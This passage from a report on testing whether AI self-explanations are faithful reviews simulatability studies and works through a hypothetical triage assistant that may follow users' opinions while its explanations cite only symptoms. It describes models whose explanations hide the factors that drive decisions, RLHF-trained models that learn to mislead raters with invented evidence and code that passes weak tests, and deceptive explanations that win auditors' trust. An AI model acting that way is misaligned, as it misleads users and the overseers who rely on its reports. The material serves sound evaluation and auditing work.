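A study with enough nurses and the right controls can still mislead because of the messages it uses. If the triage testers change only the symptoms, explanations that cite symptoms will probably help the nurses predict the answers, but the study won't test the effect of the user's opinion.

### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues developed a method that several later studies build on. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly was hard to get there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

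The method has three steps.

1. A language model reads the explanation and writes related questions whose answers a reader could infer from it (ten for each explanation of a yes/no factual question).
2. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation. They infer the target model's answer to each new question or mark it as impossible to infer.
3. The researchers discard the questions that people marked as impossible and put the rest to the target model.

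Let m be the number of questions left. Precision is the share of them on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer:

precision = (1/m) Σ [1 if the inferred answer to x′ is the model's answer, otherwise 0].

Generality is how varied the remaining questions are. With α as a measure of similarity between two questions, such as the share of words they have in common,

generality = 1 − [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ α(x′, x″),

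where the sum runs over all pairs of different questions. "Humans do not eat meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it supports predictions about a wider range of questions.

On the factual questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where chance is 50%. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, so the test can detect a bad explanation.

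Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. So people agreed to some extent on which explanations were plausible, but those explanations were no better for predicting the model's answers. They conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

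The method has two weaknesses as evidence for a safety claim. It has no round without explanations, so it can't measure a simulatability gain. More seriously, the explanation largely determines which questions test it. If the triage assistant cites chest pain and a numb arm, the new questions will be about chest pain and numb arms. A message with a different opinion might never appear, or readers might mark it as impossible to infer, which would remove it from the score. In the test on factual questions, more than 40% of the generated questions dropped out this way. An explanation could therefore omit the most important influence on the answer and still have perfect precision. Chen and colleagues advise developers and users to choose the questions they care about.

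*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* adapts both measures to free text by letting the reader predict a set of possible outputs. The prediction is correct if the actual output is in the set. A question counts only if the explanation greatly narrows the possible outputs, because otherwise a reader who included every possible output in the set would always be right.

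### Seven ways to alter a question

Hong and Roth, whose 28 volunteers improved by only 2 percentage points with explanations, tested how much the choice of questions matters. They used seven variants of each yes/no question: three follow-up questions, written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and four controlled edits. The table shows how often the volunteers correctly predicted GPT-4's answers, with 100 predictions per row in each round.

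| Altered question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed premise ("If sea level were 4,000 meters higher...") | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced word ("a car" becomes "a sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Added context ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger...") | 76% | 82% |

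The gains range from −2 to +6 points. With 100 predictions in each round, even the 6-point gain has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the human results don't show that explanations help more with one kind of edit than another. But some edits made prediction much harder than others, since people's accuracy without any explanation ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers had altered the question.

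The explanations helped language models much more. Accuracy rose by about 31 points on average for a weaker predictor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for a stronger one, GPT-4.1. Replacing a word was the edit that gave the weaker predictor its largest gain in four of six settings, while changing a quantity was among the edits that gave the stronger one its largest gains. With added context, the stronger predictor was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one, so it had less room to improve.

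These gains are not comparable with the volunteers' 2 points, because the volunteers had to guess every time, while the language models could decline to answer, which Hong and Roth counted as an error. In one typical setting, explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%, but much of that gain came from answering more questions. The predictor attempted 91.4% of them instead of 56.6%, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, which is about half the reported gain.

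### Pairs that differ in one or two features

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most earlier test inputs were poor. Altering one feature at a time can't show how features combine. Edits by a language model can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause at or after 40. If a question differs too much from the original, it tests the model's knowledge of the world. For example, if a model's explanation is that it compares objects by weight, nobody can predict its answer to whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill without knowing what weight it assigns to the bill.

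Their procedure avoids inventing edits.

1. Take seven existing datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars.
2. Sort numbers such as age into bands, and find pairs of records that differ in at most two features. (The dilemmas have no fixed features, so those pairs differ in how many people of each kind are in danger.)
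3. Turn each record into a short description. Ask the target model for a yes/no answer, or a choice between two outcomes, and an explanation.
4. Have a predictor guess the target model's answer to the second description by counterfactual simulation, once without the explanation and once with it.

They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 18 target models and five language models as predictors. Their score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

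NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

NSG is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove, after subtracting any new errors they cause. It is 1 if predictions become perfect, 0 if accuracy doesn't change, and negative if the explanations cause more errors than they remove. NSG is measured relative to the original errors because a 4-point gain is more impressive when there were few errors to remove. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained 4 points both on replaced words, where the NSG is 0.17, and on changed premises, where it is 0.06.

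The score becomes unstable when the predictor is nearly perfect without explanations. If it gets 95 of 100 pairs right without them, one more correct answer with them raises the NSG by 0.20, while a drop to 85 makes it −2. In practice the maximum is below 1, because nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Explanations from both models scored about 35%.

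### Results for 18 models

Explanations improved predictions for every target model by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gives NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table's last column shows the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
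| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

This is much better evidence for self-explanations than the human studies provide, and it covers far newer models. But the prompts asked for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, so the triage assistant's one-sentence explanations might do worse. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score overall.

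Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue ahead, killing four men, explaining that it was generally preferable not to swerve. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and again killed the men. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so these percentages may include errors that the explanation didn't cause.

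The average also hides large differences between datasets. Averaged over the target models, NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the self-driving dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas (95% interval −44.9% to −17.4%). Gemma 3 27B had an NSG of 34.9% on the main test but 2.9% on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes. A developer could truthfully report almost any of these figures by choosing which dataset to use.

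Mayne and colleagues also checked whether highly misleading explanations were more common when particular features differed between the two records. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.83 times as common when radiation therapy differed as when it didn't. In the income data, the ratio was about 1 for race, sex and age. They suggest that models mostly have trouble describing the factors most relevant to the task and are not hiding social bias.

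A ratio of 1 is weak evidence for that, because it covers every pair in which race changed, including those where the answer stayed the same. If race affected a model's answers only occasionally and its explanations never mentioned this, the ratio could still be close to 1. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned over $50,000 and gave her job as the main reason, without mentioning race or marital status. It predicted the opposite for an otherwise identical manager who was Black and divorced.

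Because two features changed at once, nobody can tell whether race or marital status caused the difference. Pairs like this are good for measuring how well explanations predict a model's behavior in general, but not for testing a claim about one factor, such as the user's opinion.

### Where the gain comes from

Without explanations, the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study often predicted a change of answer that didn't happen. Among pairs where the target model's answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% of the time with them. All five predictors made this error less often with explanations.

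This improvement is real, but it may account for the whole gain. Explanations raised gpt-oss-20b's overall accuracy by 10.9 points and its accuracy on unchanged pairs by 17.2. If both figures cover the same pairs and the answer stayed the same in more than 63% of them (10.9/17.2), then explanations must have lowered its accuracy on the pairs where the answer changed. A share that high is quite possible when records differ in only one or two features. The threshold is similar for two of the other predictors and higher for the remaining two. An explanation can therefore get a good NSG by making predictors more likely to assume that a small change won't affect the answer, even though safety claims usually concern the cases where it does.

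Any sensible discussion of the case might also help a predictor. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The models' own explanations had NSGs of 30% to 36%, and the substitutes had 28% to 33%. In each of the five families, the models' own explanations scored higher, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

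The researchers infer that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions, although another test, CHIVE, found no sign of it. In one example of what such knowledge might look like, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low pay. When the researchers gave her a longer tenure and more education, only GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when they saw each model's own explanation, but got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

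On average, though, the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain came from information about the task that another capable model could supply. If the triage company reports that its explanations help nurses predict the assistant, an auditor should ask whether a doctor's reasons for the same answers would have helped as much.

The format of the explanation matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small open models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. The attributions came from a method that alters parts of the passage and records how the output changes. The table gives the range of gains across the three models. A prediction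 counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and its top words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
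| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Highlighting a single word did not help the predictor, and quoting a whole sentence helped much more than rewriting the attribution more fluently. A nurse would probably also struggle to use a heatmap that marks only the word "chest".

Most of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning again came from information about the task. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate each target model, with or without its explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped, and the attributions' earlier good results did not carry over to this test.

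Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to users were more useful than their much longer reasoning. One likely reason is the choice of test pairs. Long reasoning about a passage may contain facts that help with another question about the same passage, but when the pair describes two nearly identical patients, a short list of decisive factors may be easier to apply. A developer can't assume that the format that works better for one kind of pair will work better for another.

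### Whether the measure keeps its signal

Mayne and colleagues claim another advantage for NSG. They expect planted cues to change fewer answers as models improve, which would leave planted-cue tests with nothing to measure. They quote the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic admits that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. NSG doesn't depend on models being swayed by planted cues. Even an excellent model should change its answer when a patient's relevant symptoms change, so its explanations will always have behaviour to predict.

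That argument is sound but incomplete. Planted cues still work, and in Young's study of 12 open models, hints changed more than 10,000 answers. NSG also depends on the predictor. The published accuracies give an NSG of 33% to 36% for the three weaker predictors but only 23% to 24% for the two stronger ones, which made predictions for a smaller sample of pairs. The normalization doesn't fully correct for a predictor's ability, so scores are comparable only if the same predictors produced them. If a developer switches to better predictors, the score may fall even though the explanations are just as good.

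More importantly, NSG measures whether explanations describe ordinary influences on ordinary cases, while a planted cue tests whether they mention an influence the model might have a reason to leave out. Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness in settings where a model might obscure its reasoning. They also warn that NSG, as an average, may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

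### The triage case in 200 pairs

Suppose the triage testers put together 200 pairs of messages, with many borderline cases. For each pair, one nurse predicts the second answer without the explanation and another predicts it with the explanation. The number of correct predictions rises from 140 to 158, so accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79 and

NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30.

The company could report that its explanations remove 30% of nurses' errors, about the same as the result for commercial models in Mayne and colleagues' study. The testers then divide the pairs by what changed and by whether the assistant's answer flipped.

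| What changed | Answer | Pairs | Correct without | Correct with | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion only | Flipped | 20 | 8 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Opinion only | Same | 60 | 44 | 56 | 0.75 |
| A symptom | Flipped | 50 | 34 | 42 | 0.50 |
| A symptom | Same | 70 | 54 | 56 | 0.13 |
| All pairs | | 200 | 140 | 158 | 0.30 |

The first row contains the failure that the safety claim is about. When a changed opinion flips the answer, nurses who have read explanations that cite only symptoms are right in 4 of 20 cases, compared with 8 of 20 without explanations. This drop is hard to see in the overall score because each group is weighted by the number of errors nurses make without explanations, and the first group accounts for only 12 of those 60 errors.

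The problem appears only if the testers separate the opinion pairs from the symptom pairs and then also separate the flips. Over all 80 opinion pairs, correct predictions rise from 52 to 60, which gives a respectable NSG of 0.29.

Looking only at the flips would be unfair in the other direction. Any explanation that makes people expect stability will do badly on flips, and a nurse who always predicted a flip would score 100% on them, so the testers need both rows. Accuracy falls from 40% to 20% on the flips and rises from 73% to 93% on the other opinion pairs, which leaves the average of the two rates at 57%. The explanations made nurses more likely to predict "no change" whenever the opinion changed, but no better at telling when the opinion mattered.

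Twenty pairs are too few to show that the explanations do harm. If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least as large as 8 versus 4 would occur about 30% of the time. Detecting a real fall from 40% to 20% with 80% power would take about 80 independent predictions in each condition, by the usual formula. But whatever the nurses predicted, the company's claim is doubtful if changing only the opinion flips 20 of 80 answers and resending a message unchanged flips far fewer.

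### Which pairs and scores to report

Mayne and colleagues' method of finding natural pairs works better on tables of records than on messages. Two users rarely describe the same symptoms and differ only in their opinion, so the triage testers will have to make pairs by editing real messages. They should choose the edits before reading the explanations, and include control pairs as well as pairs that test the claim.

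| Pair | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The same message sent twice | Measures how often the answer changes by chance |
| A reworded message with the same symptoms and opinion | Measures the effect of wording alone |
| Only the opinion changed, in either direction | Tests the company's claim |
| A decisive symptom changed | Checks that nurses can predict a change that the explanation should reveal |
| The opinion and a symptom both changed | Shows whether the opinion matters more with some symptoms than others |

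For each kind of pair, the testers should report how many answers flipped and how many of those flips went from "urgent" to "not urgent". They should also report the nurses' accuracy with and without explanations, separately for flipped and unflipped answers, as counts with intervals. NSG is a useful summary for the whole set and for large groups. In a group of 20, it is too unstable to report without the counts, since one prediction in the first row of the triage results changes it by 0.08.

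The testers should also include two comparison explanations. A doctor's or another model's reasons for the same answer show how much of the gain comes from general medical knowledge. An explanation of the answer the assistant rejected, like those Chen and colleagues made their models write, should make predictions clearly worse. If it doesn't, the test can't be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, and a high score for the company's explanations is little evidence that they are good.

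The testers should name the subgroups before collecting any predictions, because a developer who chooses them afterwards can always find a few that look excellent.

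## How human and LLM predictors go wrong

A simulatability score depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. Nurses in a prediction study have to read every explanation, but on a busy telephone line they might skip them. A large language model (LLM) used in place of the nurses isn't subject to boredom, but its training may include enough medicine for it to guess the answers without using the explanation.

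### Trust, attention and missed errors

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with the real task it stood in for. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained half its decisions by showing four plates it classed as similar, and the other half by listing the main ingredients it recognised.

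In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision from the explanation and the plate's true fat content. In the second, people judged the plates themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's answers and explanations to help.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust in it (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the food: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
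| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred different explanations in different tasks. Both differences in trust are statistically significant but small. The last row matters more for safety. In the real task, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. The first experiment did not reveal this, because people predicted the AI equally well with either explanation.

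Overall accuracy would also have hidden the problem. Because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the figures in the table work out to about 74% correct with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. People who saw explanations got 74% right, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's answers, but the AI alone would have got 75%, so having a person check its work gained nothing on average.

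Buçinca and colleagues think people pay more attention to the explanations in the prediction task because they can't predict the AI without working through them, whereas someone judging a plate can ignore the explanation and accept the answer. They also asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them read more carefully. If the triage company watches nurses talk through its explanations in a usability session, the nurses may read more carefully than they would at work.

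The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the tasks differed in more than attention, since only the people predicting the AI knew the true fat content. The study shows that prediction scores can miss an important difference, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Its evidence against trust ratings is more direct and agrees with Hase and Bansal's finding that ratings didn't predict usefulness.

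### Explanations that omit the real reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, designed explanations to make people trust a bad model. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use when advising judges on bail. The students most wanted it to use previous jail terms and failures to appear in court, and they objected most to race and gender. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not the two facts the students favoured.

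The researchers also built three explanations of the model, each a short set of if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and both favoured facts | 98.9% | 10% |
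| Rules with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two favoured facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row had only about ten students, but a rise from 10% to 70% or more is too large to put down to chance, though the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much.

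An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which its rules give the same prediction as the model:

fidelity = 1 − P(E(x) ≠ B(x)),

where x is a case drawn from the data, E is the explanation and B is the model. It is tempting to treat high fidelity as proof that an explanation is accurate. But Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and cite the wrong feature, if that feature always has the same value as the one the model uses. In practice, a high-fidelity explanation can leave out a forbidden feature whenever the permitted ones predict it well enough.

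The reasons the students gave were mostly about whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. If it didn't, they assumed the model didn't use them. The triage company asks auditors to make the same assumption about the user's opinion.

Changing a defendant's race and nothing else could expose such a model. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) proves the general case, that if two inputs differ in only one feature and get different decisions, explanations that never credit that feature have left something out. People are less reliable at detecting deceptive explanations, and in the paper's experiment with 200 participants, altered feature attributions could fool them.

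Letting people question the model may help. Six more law students explored the bail model with software that could show, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. The sample was tiny, and the software wasn't designed to hide anything.

Explanations don't always influence people this much. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people to label tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and it highlighted the words that drove its decision, random words or nothing. Its accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did, and even faithful explanations didn't make people trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. With the most accurate classifier, both faithful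 and random explanations reduced trust.

The two studies are compatible. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so Papenmeier and colleagues' participants could see the classifier failing. The law students had only a description of the model and no decisions to check. Someone asking the triage assistant about chest pain is in a similar position, because they're asking about something they can't judge themselves.

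### Training on human approval

Ordinary training may unintentionally produce misleading explanations. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more correct or only more convincing. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each answer, and another wrote Python programs. The researchers recruited 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes for each program. For each task, participants judged outputs for 250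 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

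The models barely improved at either task, but people approved of their outputs more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it isolates how convincing the wrong outputs were. In the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of answers after the model's training, which is worse than random guessing.

After training, the question-answering models cherry-picked or invented evidence and wrote consistent arguments with subtle flaws. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators wrote. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train on, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest available tests. Students in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

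They also tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did no better than chance on their own models, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a tool that detects planted deception will also detect unplanned deception.

This evidence is limited because the models had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The reward for programs was also designed to imitate hurried checking. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls the study the closest prior result to its own, but that paper is about invented citations, so it doesn't replicate the experiment with newer models.

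### Why approval favours plausible explanations

In all these cases, approval is a poor guide to which explanation to keep. When people judged food, a designer who kept the explanation they trusted more would have let more errors through. Lakkaraju and Bastani's software searched for rules that mentioned what law students liked, and Wen and colleagues' training rewarded what evaluators tended to accept. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes a similar problem with references. To tell whether an answer is sourced or only looks sourced, someone has to check the references, which takes a lot of work.

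A simple calculation shows how little approval can do for accuracy. Suppose a developer generates n explanations of an answer and keeps the most plausible. If plausibility and precision follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the winner's precision exceeds the average by

ρ × e(n) standard deviations,

where e(n) is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. For 16 explanations, e(n) is about 1.77, so the winner is 1.77 standard deviations more plausible than average. If ρ is 0.012, the correlation that Chen, Zhong and colleagues found, its precision is only 0.02 standard deviations above average.

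Plausibility and precision can also conflict, which is worse than being unrelated. Raters may approve of a true argument for a right answer, but they will approve of an argument for a wrong answer only if it is misleading. For example, doctors would give lower ratings to a triage assistant that admitted to following the user's opinion. Training on those ratings would discourage the admission, whether or not the assistant stopped following the opinion.

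An auditor should ask whether the company used people's ratings to choose or train its explanations. If it did, good ratings are not evidence that the explanations are faithful. The auditor should also be wary of conclusions from reviewers who could see only what the raters saw.

### Simulated evaluations

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed simulated evaluations, or SimEvals, to reduce the need for human studies. SimEvals replace the human participant with an ordinary machine-learning model that starts with no knowledge of the task.

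1. Collect cases that contain exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and label each one with the correct response.
2. Train the stand-in on some of the cases.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Repeat with each type of explanation and with none, and compare the accuracies.

The researchers then gave similar tasks to people on Mechanical Turk, with 20 people for each type of explanation. In one task, people judged whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. In the other, they judged whether the model's training data was faulty because someone had filled in missing ages with the average age. SHAP is a feature-attribution method, and a GAM is a simple model that adds up the effects of each feature.

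| Task | Explanation | Stand-in | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (model's predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When the stand-in did far better with one explanation than another, people did too. But the stand-in's accuracy is a poor estimate of human accuracy. People scored below 70% even where the stand-in was nearly perfect. On the second task, the stand-in reached 75.9% accuracy with LIME, while people who saw LIME did no better than guessing.

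Chen and colleagues intend SimEvals for screening explanations before a human study, and the method is most useful for ruling explanations out. If a model standing in for people can't learn to predict the right responses from 1,000 training examples, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. People are then unlikely to succeed unless they have relevant knowledge that the model lacks. If the model succeeds, the explanation contains the information, but people may not be able to find it.

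A third comparison is less convincing. The stand-in reproduced Hase and Bansal's ranking, which put LIME ahead of both Anchor and no explanation. But it received an explanation of each input it had to predict, so LIME could have given away the answers. Hase and Bansal's design prevented this. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), SimEvals reproduced the result of an earlier user study of fraud detection, which found no significant difference between three explanation methods. The sample was small, though, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

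A SimEvals stand-in has no cognitive biases either. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, gives this as a reason simulation can't yet replace people.

### LLMs that solve the task themselves

An LLM is a more convenient stand-in because it needs no training for the role, but it already knows a lot about most tasks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested how much this matters, using four LLMs with up to 15 billion parameters. The target models sorted texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, or biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Each LLM predicted a target model's output on new texts. In the most basic condition, it saw only the task description and category names. Other conditions added 20 examples with the target model's outputs, explanations, or both.

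The researchers chose texts so that the target model was right on half of them. Always giving the correct category would therefore score 0.5. Yet with no examples and no explanations, the LLMs scored above 0.7 on several datasets. If a is the share of the target model's correct outputs that an LLM predicts and b is the share of its errors,

score = (a + b) / 2.

Since a can't exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires b to be at least 0.4. The LLMs therefore predicted at least 40% of the target model's mistakes without any information about that model, presumably because the same ambiguous texts misled them too. Balancing right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, doesn't prevent this.

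The shortcut was clearest with film reviews from the website IMDB, where the LLMs classified the reviews themselves instead of predicting the target model's outputs. Even with only the category names, every LLM gave the correct category more than 90% of the time, but across all the conditions they matched the target model's outputs only 45% to 53% of the time.

Explanations made little difference. Three of the four LLMs typically scored one to three points higher when given descriptions of the concepts the target model used, but reasons written in ordinary language didn't reliably help them. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, generally did worse with explanations. On average, predictions from any two conditions matched 77% to 90% of the time.

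The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. For the biographies, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another offered only two words, "Scholarship" and "Professor", both as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with either method. Telling the LLM to reproduce the target model's output even when it disagreed generally made its predictions worse.

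These results could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the LLMs ignored useful information in them. Poché and colleagues favour the second interpretation, partly because the clearest gains came on texts with easily confused emotions, where an LLM's own guesses were less reliable. But they say their observations don't establish that the LLMs ignored the explanations. Their study had no human participants, and larger LLMs, or ones that reason before answering, might behave differently. The larger predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study did gain from explanations.

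### Hidden names and leaked labels

One way to stop an LLM from solving the task directly is to replace category names with labels such as "Class_1". The LLM then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations.

Hiding the category names rewards explanations that reveal them. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless explanation that only named the category, such as "surgeon" for the output "surgeon". It changed the average score by just 0.002 when the names were visible, but when they were hidden it scored 0.022 above the best real method and 0.138 above no explanation. The LLM could learn from it which label stood for which category, but nothing about how the target model worked. Removing the names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a telling detail can also reveal a category.

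Poché and colleagues recommend including a useless explanation of this kind whenever the labels are hidden. They also advise testers to:

- include more of the target model's errors than would occur naturally
- use several LLMs, report each one's results separately and favour the more capable ones
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their significance
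- use new or difficult tasks that LLMs can't easily solve from what they already know.

The triage testers can't easily follow the last recommendation, because LLMs are trained on a lot of text about chest pain. They will need to find out how much an LLM can predict from medical knowledge alone.

### Deciding when a stand-in will do

LLM stand-ins can lead testers to underestimate or overestimate how much explanations help people. Poché and colleagues' LLMs may have ignored useful explanations, while Hong and Roth's gained far more from explanations than their volunteers did, although the two scores weren't directly comparable. No standard correction will fix both problems, so testers need to compare their stand-in with people on the task they are studying. The triage testers could do this in five steps.

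1. Decide how closely the stand-in must match the nurses, for example a gain within five points of theirs on each kind of message pair.
2. Give nurses and the stand-in the same pairs, and make both answer every one.
3. Include rounds with no explanation, with the company's explanation, and with an empty one that only restates the answer ("This needs urgent care because it is urgent").
4. Compare their accuracy on each kind of pair, then compare their predictions item by item.
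5. Use the stand-in only for the kinds of pair on which it passed, and repeat the pilot if the assistant, the stand-in or the style of explanation changes.

If the empty explanation helps as much as the company's, the gain doesn't come from the reasons the company gives. If the stand-in predicts almost perfectly without any explanation, the test can't show whether explanations help.

Suppose the testers run a stand-in on the 200 pairs from the previous section. The table shows how many predictions were correct without and with the company's explanations.

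| Pairs | Nurses | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed, answer flipped (20) | 8 → 4 | 12 → 11 |
| Opinion changed, answer stayed the same (60) | 44 → 56 | 42 → 49 |
| A symptom changed (120) | 88 → 98 | 86 → 98 |
| All pairs (200) | 140 → 158 | 140 → 158 |

The totals are identical, but testing only the LLM stand-in would have missed the most important result. When the opinion flipped the answer, the explanations halved the nurses' accuracy but hardly affected the stand-in's. The stand-in may have learned that chatbots tend to agree with users, and so predicted flips that the nurses didn't. The testers could consider using it for symptom pairs but not for opinion pairs. A real pilot would need far more than 20 flips.

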